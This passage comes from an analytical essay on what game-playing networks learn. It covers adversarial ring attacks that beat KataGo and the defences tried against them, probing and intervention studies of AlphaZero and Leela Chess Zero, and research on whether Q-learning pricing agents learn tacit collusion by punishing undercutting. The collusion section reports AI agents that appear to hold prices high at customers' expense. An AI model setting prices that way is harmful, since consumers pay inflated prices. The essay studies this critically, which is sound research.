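*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developers had already begun the simplest in December 2022, when they started a small share of self-play games (0.08% at first) from positions with rings. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against them.

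The second defence alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The third replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer trained from scratch by self-play. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, and if convolution caused the weakness, this version should not have had it.

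| Defence | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions (May 2024 network) | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | not given | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table won by capturing a ring. Another adversary used a different trick to beat a KataGo network from December 2023 in 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rules against repeating a position stop it from recapturing. The nine-round version was also weaker at ordinary Go than the KataGo network it started from, losing 66% of their games.

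The transformer result counts against the idea that convolution alone causes the error. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn about rings. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the error.

The newest KataGo network the researchers attacked dates from May 2024. By then, training on ring positions had increased the compute needed for an attack, so further training could have made later networks harder to beat. These results don't show how KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks would fare against a newly trained adversary.

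### A missing concept or a concept with a gap

The networks may never have had the human concept of a group's safety. Tseng and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". They say that an amateur could defend against these attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring first. This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, but the adversary's low rank on the public server gives it some support. A person who understands liberties can count them on a group of any shape, including one they have never seen.

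One could reply that KataGo has the concept but misapplies it in some cases. It judges the safety of ordinary groups extremely well, and we don't usually take people's blind spots as proof that they lack a concept. Some of the network's channels also respond when a ring closes, so it may be too strong to claim that the network fails to represent rings, though that response could be the miscount itself rather than recognition of a ring.

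The results of further training favour the view that KataGo had learned a different procedure from the human rule. If it had the human rule and had merely seen too few rings, examples of rings should have fixed the problem fairly generally, whereas with a different procedure, training might correct only rings like those in the examples. Each round of the nine-round defence produced a network that beat the previous adversary, but new adversaries kept winning with rings that differed in size, position or the shape of the stones inside, differences that hardly matter to a person.

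If Wu's hypothesis is right, the network passes liberty counts from stone to stone, whereas a person counts each liberty once. These are different procedures even on ordinary groups, where both give the correct count, so "gap" is a misleading word for the problem. Ordinary games could hardly reveal the difference, because the two procedures give different results only when stones form a loop.

Du suggested looking for the mechanism that counts liberties in Leela Zero. Leela Zero is a better subject for this than KataGo because it receives only the stones and whose turn it is. If its internal count rose when a stone closed the ring but the true number of liberties stayed the same, that would be direct evidence of double counting.

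## Chess: human concepts and openings in AlphaZero

Chess players judge positions using shared concepts such as material, king safety, how freely the pieces can move and what each side threatens. Material is the total value of a side's pieces, counting a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by self-play, without human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched its network for these concepts. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author.

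AlphaZero's network, like AlphaGo Zero's, takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. It has 20 blocks of layers between input and output, and each block outputs 16,384 numbers, called activations. If the network has a concept of king safety, some pattern in these numbers should track how safe the king is.

### Linear probes

McGrath and colleagues treated a concept as a function that assigns a number to every position. They took many of these functions from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers wrote formulas for concepts such as king safety, and added 116 of their own. Stockfish's king safety score depends on the number and type of pieces attacking the squares around the king, the pawns sheltering it, and similar features.

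A linear probe tries to predict c from a weighted sum of the activations. If z is the list of activations after one block, the probe computes

g(z) = w · z + b,

where w holds one weight per activation and b is a constant. Training the probe means choosing w and b to minimise the average of (g(z) − c)², plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a few activations. For yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the player is in check, the probe converts the sum into a probability. The network itself stays fixed throughout. The probe is deliberately simple, because a more powerful one might work out king safety from the positions of the pieces by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

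The researchers drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human chess. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 distinct positions from these games and tested numerical concepts on 30,000 others. The score for a numerical concept was

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled the accuracy so that random guessing scores 0. They trained a separate probe for every block at many stages of training, which showed when each concept became readable and where in the network.

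Most concepts were hard to read until about step 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, scores typically rose over the first ten blocks and then levelled off. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), an earlier and longer version of the paper, reports that the probe for Stockfish's total score, which combines all its concepts, reached an r² above 0.75 by block 10 after 64,000 steps. Its squared errors were therefore less than a quarter of those from guessing the average. A few concepts scored close to zero throughout. Most of the poorly read concepts concerned pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's only bishop. The penalty on weights may explain some of these failures, because it limits the probe to a few activations and there are usually many pawns on the board.

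A probe's good score must be compared with a baseline before it counts as evidence that the network learned something. Probes could read each side's piece count directly from the input, so finding it in later blocks is not evidence of learning. Probes on an untrained network provide a baseline, and they scored poorly for many concepts. McGrath and colleagues also trained probes to predict random numbers, and these scored zero. This control is weak because no probe could predict a new random number for a position it had not seen.

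### Readable and used

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the activations contain information about a concept. The network may not use that information. The probe may also be detecting a correlated feature instead of the concept, such as a pattern of pieces that usually accompanies a safe king. Testing on new positions from human games does not rule this out, because the same correlation holds in those games.

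To see how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's judgement, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the network's forecast v from the concept values alone, using

v ≈ tanh(w · c + b),

where c is now a list of concept values and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. When they used only the differences in piece counts, the weights settled near the standard piece values after 128,000 steps. This supports the claim that the standard values are good ones, but it says little about how the network works. As an article by ChessBase notes, one can also obtain piece values by predicting the results of games. Any sufficiently accurate forecast should therefore produce similar weights, whatever procedure lies behind it.

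Among Stockfish's broader concepts, material gained weight early in training, while the weights of king safety, threats and mobility increased substantially only from about 32,000 steps. "Imbalance", which compares combinations of pieces such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight, kept a weight close to zero in the forecast. Probes could read it in early blocks but not in the last one. The network may represent imbalance but hardly use it, or may use it for some intermediate calculation.

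The researchers also examined the positions where the probe made its largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score. In 12 of these positions, the probe gave White a higher score than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in the middle of an exchange because its search plays the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to account for the capture. Because the two programs divide the work differently between evaluation and search, a perfect match with Stockfish's formula would have been surprising.

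McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation. If a researcher changed the activations that encode king safety and AlphaZero began to attack or defend differently, that would be evidence that the network uses them. It is hard to change only one concept by changing the position on the board. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger also puts the king in check. Editing the activations directly avoids this problem, but it may produce a combination of activations that never occurs in play, and the network's response could then be meaningless.

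### Probes and behaviour in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, combined probes with tests of play to study an agent trained by AlphaZero's method on Hex. In Hex, two players fill hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. One basic concept is the "bridge", two pieces that can connect through either of two empty cells, so if the opponent fills one, the player fills the other. Another is the "dead cell", an empty cell that cannot affect the result no matter who fills it.

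They used a stronger control than random numbers. They rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which preserved the information but made the patterns meaningless in Hex. They then subtracted probe accuracy on these boards from probe accuracy on the real ones. Ladder patterns, which run along an edge and have few possible arrangements, would have looked like some of the best-learned concepts by raw accuracy, but they scored low after the subtraction.

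To test play, the researchers built 100 boards for each concept. On boards for seven useful patterns, including the bridge, the agent would win if it played the pattern's moves and lose otherwise. By the end of training, it could use all seven to win. It was worse at avoiding useless moves, and in 25% of the relevant tests it filled cells that could not affect the game. Probes also detected the concepts for useless moves less well.

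The wasted moves do not prove that the agent lacked the concept of a dead cell. Its reward depended only on winning, so wasting moves once a win was certain carried no penalty. Passing a test is also ambiguous, since Lovering and colleagues point out that an agent could pass all the tests for useful patterns with a single rule, "interrupt the opponent's soon-to-be-winning chain". But success rates varied between patterns, which suggests that the particular pattern mattered.

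The agent's play began to improve before the probe scores did. The researchers suggest that the search found the right moves first, and that the network learned the concepts as it was trained to imitate the search. Probing the network alone can therefore make a concept seem to appear later than when the complete program first used it. Lovering and colleagues did not alter the activations either, so they could not show that the agent used the information their probes found to choose the winning moves.

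### Interventions and look-ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) later ran such interventions on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They switched off its search and asked whether the network alone looks ahead, as people do when they imagine a move, the reply and their next move. It might instead rely on patterns in the current position, such as a knight that can attack two pieces at once.

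They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. As in Du's work on ladders in Go, they replaced some of the network's activations with those from a slightly altered board. They chose alterations that changed the strong network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, so that simple patterns were unlikely to explain the difference.

The network stores separate activations for each square. In layer 10, the researchers replaced the activations for the square where the player's second move would land. This reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. When they instead altered whichever remaining square had the largest effect in each puzzle, not counting the first move's destination, the average reduction was only 0.55. They also found a single number, out of about 1.5 million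 of its kind, that controls the flow of information from the second move's destination to the first's. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. A reduction of 1.5 is enough to lower the probability from 50% to 18%.

A probe could also predict the second move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network. The interventions show that the network used this information, which the probe alone could not show. In Go, by contrast, Du found that activations that seemed to play out a ladder had no effect on the decision.

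The results do not show that the network calculates as a person does. Jenner and colleagues tested only whether it follows one line of play, whereas players often compare several. They also selected difficult puzzles that the network had solved. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, typically because the player had sacrificed a piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

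Even when look-ahead works, it may not decide the network's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated these tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and attributed the failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. Researchers have also used interventions to study simpler habits. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Litman found a component in a small chess network, Maia-3, that suppresses aimless knight moves.

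Chess960 offers another kind of test. It shuffles the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns, but material, king safety and mobility matter as much as in standard chess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that a network rated 2750 in standard chess, well above most grandmasters, fell close to amateur level in Chess960. A grandmaster would also play worse without familiar openings, but not nearly that much worse. The network was not AlphaZero, so AlphaZero's concepts might carry over better.

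### Openings over training and over five centuries

The opening is where AlphaZero's choices are easiest to compare with the human record. McGrath and colleagues set the network's preferences during training beside games going back to the fifteenth century. They measured the variety of first moves by their entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of each move. An entropy of H bits is equivalent to an even choice among 2^H moves.

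| | Entropy of White's first move | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, start of training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero, after a million steps | 2.86 bits | 7.3 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| Top human games, late twentieth century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |

People began with an overwhelming preference for 1. e4, which moves the pawn in front of the king two squares, and gradually added alternatives, while AlphaZero began with every move about equally likely and discarded most of them. These opposite trends partly reflect the starting points, since an untrained network starts without any chess tradition. The early human record is also thin, with only 135 games from before 1800, and includes few beginners. The final figures are not quite comparable because AlphaZero's training games included random variation to encourage exploration, which kept some probability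 on moves it would rarely choose in a serious game.

AlphaZero and human players agreed more on which moves are good. Between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, AlphaZero came to favour 1. e4 and 1. d4, the two most popular first moves in human chess. Over the same period, the combined probability of four standard replies to 1. e4 rose from 20% to 80%. The network had learned most of the value of material shortly before this. Human beginners also learn what the pieces are worth before they study openings, although this may simply be because judging an opening requires knowing what the pieces are worth.

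Separate training runs sometimes settled on different opening moves. In the Ruy Lopez, White's third move brings out a bishop to attack a knight. Black can reply with the Berlin defence, 3...Nf6, or attack the bishop with a pawn, 3...a6. The table shows the probabilities that four networks gave to Black's replies after a million training steps.

| Training run | 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
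|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

For years many players thought the Berlin slightly worse than 3...a6, but since Kramnik championed it at the highest level, many now consider the two equally good. Before then, an observer would have said that two of the four runs had rediscovered the best reply and two had missed it. From a single run, the researchers might have concluded that self-play leads to whichever move that run settled on. The four runs suggest that both moves are strong and that chance early in training decides between them. The concepts varied less between runs, as probes on a second run became accurate at similar points in training and in similar parts of the network.

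### Kramnik's reading of the games

Before seeing the other results, Kramnik studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. In his view, the version at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, and the one at 32,000 evaluated it soundly. He thought the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety, and that by 128,000 the program was much better at evaluating which attacks would succeed. This order roughly matches the order in which the concepts gained weight in the network's forecasts.

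The agreement is useful because Kramnik's assessment, unlike the probes, is based on actual play. It is not fully independent, since he would naturally describe any improvement in the terms that human players use. Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics, the short forcing sequences that win material, before long-term positional play. This was easier to test. The researchers had successive versions play 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, the program gained 365 rating points in the tactical games and 343 in the quiet ones. From 64,000 to 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. The differences are in the direction Kramnik expected, but they are small, and the researchers describe them as circumstantial evidence in the 2021 version.

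### Concepts outside human games

Probes for human concepts can find only what AlphaZero shares with people. Even if every probe had scored perfectly, most of the network's knowledge could still be unknown to human players. McGrath and colleagues' results are consistent with this possibility, since most scores stopped rising halfway through the network and the researchers could explain little of what the later blocks compute.

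Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts without starting from a human list. They took positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and compared the line of play that its search preferred with lines it had rejected. For each concept, they looked for a list of weights v, with as small a total size as possible, such that

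v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines. The weights thus pick out something that is more present in the plan AlphaZero chose. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

The researchers then kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero through examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because activations from AlphaZero's own games did not consistently reconstruct the concept better than activations from human games. This test measures novelty only relative to the sample of human games, so it cannot show that no player has ever had the idea.

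In the final test, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards, and all four improved. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but their counts imply at least 0.3 if each concept is treated as one observation. The improvement is probably real but less certain than the reported standard error suggests.

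It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned the specific concepts or became more willing to consider the kind of strange move that AlphaZero tends to play. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility but think it is less likely with players of this level. The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero gives some reason for doubt, because training that version on a concept's examples also improved its choices in unrelated positions. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would help distinguish the two explanations.

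The puzzles suggest that the knowledge AlphaZero shares with humans is hard to separate from the knowledge that is foreign to them. In one, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to that square. The weakness later justified giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Players already know how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but the grandmaster did not think of combining the two here. A probe for king safety might score well on this position without detecting what was new about AlphaZero's plan.

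## Pricing agents that seem to punish undercutting

In chess and Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, but two sellers who compete for the same customers can both gain by keeping their prices high. Each can still earn more in the short run by undercutting the other. If they set prices only once, both should charge the Nash price, at which neither can earn more by changing its own price alone. If they set prices repeatedly, each can respond to an undercut with a price war, and the threat may be enough to keep prices high. Economists call this "tacit collusion" when the sellers never discuss it.

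The simplest threat of this kind is the "grim trigger": charge the high price until the other seller undercuts it, then charge a Nash price forever. Suppose an undercut adds G to the cheater's profit for one period, and the price war then takes away L in every later period. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. The later losses are worth

L(d + d² + d³ + …) = L · d/(1 − d)

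today, so the threat deters cheating if

G ≤ L · d/(1 − d).

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) uses a market small enough to check this by hand. Two sellers with no costs charge whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Sixty customers will pay at most 4 and buy from the cheaper seller, splitting evenly if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge 4, each earns 30 × 4 = 120 per period. A seller who drops to 3 gets all the customers and earns 180, so G is 60. If the other seller then charges 0 forever, the cheater earns nothing from then on, so L is 120. Cheating brings no net gain if d/(1 − d) is at least 60/120, that is, if d is at least 1/3. At d = 0.95, the later losses are worth 2,280, or 38 times the gain.

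Under a grim trigger, a single mistake permanently lowers both sellers' profits. "Win-stay lose-shift" lets them recover. In this market, it charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 or both charged 1 in the previous period, and 1 otherwise. After an undercut, both sellers charge 1 and earn 30 for one period, then return to 4. The undercutter gains 60 at first and loses 90 in the next period, so the threat deters undercutting if 60 ≤ 90d, or d ≥ 2/3.

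Normann and colleagues used an agent that had learned this rule by setting prices against other learning agents. According to *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful agents in a simple market learn the same rule, which researchers had studied long before. The political scientist Robert Axelrod got a similar result in the 1980s when he evolved rules for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same temptation to cheat. Many of the successful rules resembled tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

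### Q-learning and the forced price cut

The best-known claim of this kind concerns a larger market, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Each of their two sellers was a tabular Q-learning agent. Such an agent keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every price. Here the state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so with 15 prices there are 225 states and 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, p) estimates the total discounted profit from charging p in state s and choosing the best prices afterwards. If the agent then earns a profit π and the market moves to state s′, the entry becomes

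(1 − α) · Q(s, p) + α · [π + d · max Q(s′, p′)],

where the maximum is over all prices p′. The number α, here 0.15, controls how quickly new experience replaces old. All other entries stay the same. The agent usually charges the price with the highest entry for the current state. Early in training it mostly charges random prices instead, but this exploration gradually fades out.

Each unit costs the seller 1. The Nash price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is about 1.93. Calvano and colleagues set d at 0.95, far above the value of about 0.40 required for a grim trigger in this market. Over 1,000 runs, the agents' profits ended up on average 85% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level.

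The agents could not communicate, and nobody gave them a pricing strategy, so contamination is not a serious worry. The design did make punishment possible by letting each agent see its rival's last price. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) even calls collusive equilibria "pre-programmed" by such design choices. But each agent still had to find a collusive strategy among 15²²⁵ possible policies.

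High prices could also mean that the agents had never learned that undercutting is profitable. To check this, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to undercut its rival for one period, at the price that maximized its immediate profit. Both agents then followed their learned policies. The rival cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the undercut reduced the forced agent's discounted profit, typically by 3% to 4%.

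Economists often reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing cheating, and the agents' behavior seemed to fit that definition. Other results supported this interpretation. Agents without memory, which cannot punish, earned little more than the Nash profit. Impatient agents, for whom a future price war hardly matters, also did poorly. At d = 0.35, the profit gain was only 16%, and the coarse choice of prices could account for about 12 percentage points of that. In about half of the main runs, each agent was choosing the best reply to the other in the states they visited.

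In the period after a small forced undercut, both agents cut their prices below the forced price. They then returned to the old level. Because of this "overshooting", Calvano and colleagues thought it unlikely that prices were simply settling back after a disturbance. Overshooting makes sense as a punishment but would be odd in a system that just drifts back to rest.

Their figures also fit an explanation that doesn't involve punishment. The price the rival dropped to depended little on the size of the undercut or on how high prices had been. It fell from 1.70 to about 1.53, from 1.78 to about 1.55, and from 1.93 to about 1.58. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that 1.58 is the best price in every state against a rival that prices at random, as both agents do early in training. An agent that has learned little since then about a particular pair of prices may still respond to it by charging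 about 1.58. Both agents would do this after an undercut of any size, which would also produce the overshooting. A learned punishment with a fixed low price would produce the same pattern, so these figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Earlier doubts

With 15 prices, there are far too many pairs of policies to examine one by one, so Den Boer and colleagues allowed only two prices, the Nash price and the monopoly price. This leaves 16 policies for each agent and 256 pairs, few enough to find every equilibrium. There are at most three: both agents always charge the Nash price, both use a grim trigger, or both use win-stay lose-shift. In 1,000 simulations, 41% of the pairs ended with win-stay lose-shift, 2.4% with grim triggers and 3.6% with the Nash price. The remaining pairs, about 53%, ended with policies that were not in equilibrium.

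Den Boer and colleagues concluded that the agents do not systematically learn to collude. But the 41% is rather good evidence of rediscovery, since two agents that picked their policies at random would both have win-stay lose-shift only once in 256 runs, or 0.4% of the time. The timing fits too. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that the rule becomes an equilibrium only after about 12,300 periods, when the agents explore less than 29% of the time, and hardly any pairs used it before then.

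However, these agents had only four states to learn about. Den Boer and colleagues' more serious objection is that policies without any reward-punishment scheme can also produce a price cut followed by a return to high prices. Forcing an agent to undercut therefore cannot show that the agents with 15 prices learned anything comparable.

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that aggressive price wars follow an agent's price increases as well as its price cuts. Agents sometimes settled on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punished departures from them. This behaviour is hard to interpret as a scheme for protecting high profits.

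Two other groups found high prices that punishment could not explain. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn paired agents from different runs and switched off learning, and prices fell to the Nash level on average. But *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports that prices stayed high after a change of partner when each agent could see only its own last price, and so could not detect an undercut or punish it.

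Banchio and Mantegazza studied agents without memory in the prisoner's dilemma. These agents should learn to defect, but they sometimes alternate between defecting and cooperating. They do this because each agent updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken, and learning from the same interactions makes the two agents' errors correlated. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023) that this happens only if the agents explore little.

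### Tests on frozen policies

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso brought these tests together and added new ones. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the 15-price market, then switched off learning and exploration, so that the policies could not change during a test. They measured prices with a collusion index,

(average price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price),

which averaged 0.67. The forced undercut worked as before. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their old level or cycle in 1,006, after fewer than five periods on average.

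Forcing an agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, rather than undercut, made the rival's price fall in 960 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51, before it recovered. A human seller would be unlikely to start a price war because a competitor had raised its price. But the result does not rule out punishment because, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge, a grim trigger reacts to any departure from the agreed prices. Normann and colleagues' win-stay lose-shift agent would also drop its price to 1 if its rival raised its price from 4 to 5. Calvano and colleagues make a similar point in their 2023 paper, but find it puzzling that agents learn such a response by trial and error.

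The next test concerns the return to high prices. Once the policies are frozen, each combination of prices determines the next. There are only 225 combinations, so prices must eventually settle on one or repeat a cycle, and either outcome is called an attractor. For 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents, prices reached the same attractor from every starting point. In these pairs, prices would have returned after any disturbance, so the return doesn't show whether the agents respond to cheating.

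As a null model, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used 1,024 pairs of agents whose tables they had filled with random numbers.

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attractors | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of states leading to the main attractor | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Exact return after a forced change | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods until return | 5.14 | 14.08 |
| Returns that end at an index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

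Prices are therefore only about 1.4 times as likely to return with a trained pair as with a random one (0.992/0.704). Training mainly made the return faster and the final prices higher.

A single attractor is not evidence against punishment either. In Normann and colleagues' market, two win-stay lose-shift agents follow a rule that punishes undercutting, and they return to a price of 4 from any combination of prices within two periods. Calvano and colleagues reported that prices returned from every state in 92% of their runs, which they took as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation.

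The path prices take is more informative than where they end up. In Calvano and colleagues' example, prices fell to a low level and then climbed, wherever they started. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) describes a similar pattern with four prices and treats the low prices in the middle of the path as the sign of a learned punishment. However, agents that default to a low price in any unfamiliar state would produce the same path.

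To test whether a table of 225 states can hold a punishment rule, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules into tables of that size. The first charged the Nash price whenever the rival's last price had been too low. The second did the same but then kept its price low forever, using its own last price to track that punishment had begun. When a scripted rival undercut them for five periods, the first rule punished it for exactly five periods and the second never stopped. The learned tables showed no comparable structure away from the prices that the pair of agents had settled on.

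### Unfamiliar rivals

If an agent understands the threat of a price war, it should cooperate with a rival that would start one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each of the 2,048 agents with a scripted grim-trigger rival, starting from a cooperative price. Within four periods, 1,577 agents (77%) had undercut the rival and set off a permanent price war. Against nine different scripted rivals, the average collusion index was 0.155.

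This test is harsh because the agents had never faced a grim trigger strategy in training, and the cooperative price may have differed from the one an agent had settled on with its partner. An agent that punishes any departure from its usual prices might then start a price war itself. Failing the test is good evidence that the agent had not learned a general lesson about threats, but weaker evidence that it made no threats to its old partner.

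Re-matching pairs each agent with a rival that went through the same training in a different run. Calvano and colleagues tried this in 2020 and let the agents keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered much of the way as the agents adapted. The researchers concluded that coordination was almost entirely specific to the pair that had trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept learning off and made 2,000 random matches, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134.

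The index fell just as far, to 0.138, when the agents came from different runs but their original pairs had settled on the same price. The drop is therefore not explained by agents settling on different prices and so looking like cheaters to each other. Two agents that settled on the same price should be able to hold it if they start there, but they lack a shared way of getting back to it from other prices, because each had learned to do so only with its own partner.

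Two win-stay lose-shift agents from different runs would have no such trouble in Normann and colleagues' market, and they would also cooperate with a grim trigger. These tests therefore reveal more about an agent's strategy than raising a price or counting attractors does. They are strong evidence against the claim that each agent has a general rule for punishing undercutting, but they don't rule out punishment within the original pairs. In economic theory, an equilibrium is a property of a pair of strategies, and each strategy may make sense only alongside the other.

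### Does cheating pay?

Threats work within a pair if undercutting would lower the cheater's total profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a one-period undercut was unprofitable in 946 of their 1,024 pairs (92%), which confirmed part of the original claim. On average, the cheater gained 0.035 immediately but lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards.

After such an undercut, though, the forced agent returns to its learned policy and joins the price war. A better cheater would also choose every later price. To find out how much it could earn, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held one agent's policy fixed and treated it as part of the market. This leaves the other agent with a decision problem of 225 states, which dynamic programming solves exactly by calculating the highest total profit achievable from each state. On average, the best plan earned 17.5% more than that agent's learned policy.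 Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

These figures seem to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that both agents played a best reply in about half of the runs and that the average loss was just 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two groups measured different things. On their reading, Calvano and colleagues checked whether an agent could gain by changing one price and then returning to its usual policy. A series of price changes can be profitable even if the first change alone would not be.

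Differences in training also explain part of the gap. Most of the pairs in the audit trained for a fixed two million periods, with regular restarts, whereas Calvano and colleagues trained theirs until the policies stopped changing. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same with five pairs, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few for a precise figure, but longer training seems unlikely to remove the gain altogether.

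The agents were therefore deterred from simple undercuts but not from the most profitable ones. Under repeated-game theory, a strategy must make all cheating unprofitable, and the agents had not learned one that did. That standard is demanding, and human sellers who keep prices up by threats might fail it too. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the high prices to how training ends. As exploration fades, the agents visit fewer and fewer prices, and their table entries for other states are based on old or limited experience. Neither agent tries the profitable plan, so neither learns that it would earn more.

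### Patience, memory and other kinds of learner

The strongest reply comes from varying the agents' patience and memory, which the audit did not do. If high prices persist only because nobody tries to cheat, they should also appear among agents that are impatient or have no memory. In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues tested this in a market where the sellers' products are identical, each unit costs 1 and customers pay at most 2. Agents that explored at random and had no memory settled on about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. The same kind of agents with memory also priced competitively when they were impatient (low d), but they earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit when d was high enough.

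Calvano and colleagues found high prices among impatient and memoryless agents when they used a different method of exploration, in which every entry in the table starts far too high. The agent then tries each price until the profits it earns bring that price's entry down. They call these high prices "spurious" collusion, because the agents are missing chances to earn more, and contrast it with the "genuine" collusion that random exploration produces.

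The effects of patience and memory are hard to explain unless the response to undercutting played some role in training. An exploring agent sometimes undercuts its rival and learns from what happens next. The audit is compatible with this. While the agents were still exploring, price wars may have taught them not to make simple undercuts, even though a cleverer cheater could exploit their final policies. Repeating Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's tests on agents with different values of d might show whether deterrence grows with patience or only prices do.

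Results from a different learning method also give some support to the punishment reading. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used soft actor-critic agents, which choose from a continuous range of prices and use neural networks instead of tables. After 50,000 periods, 36% of one-period undercuts were unprofitable. Frick found a reward-punishment pattern in every run where the undercut was unprofitable.

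That finding is less impressive than it sounds, because Frick kept only runs in which the undercut was unprofitable. When prices are high, the rival's reaction usually makes an undercut unprofitable, so runs selected this way are almost certain to contain something like a punishment. The pass rate was also 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level, so an agent can pass without having learned to collude.

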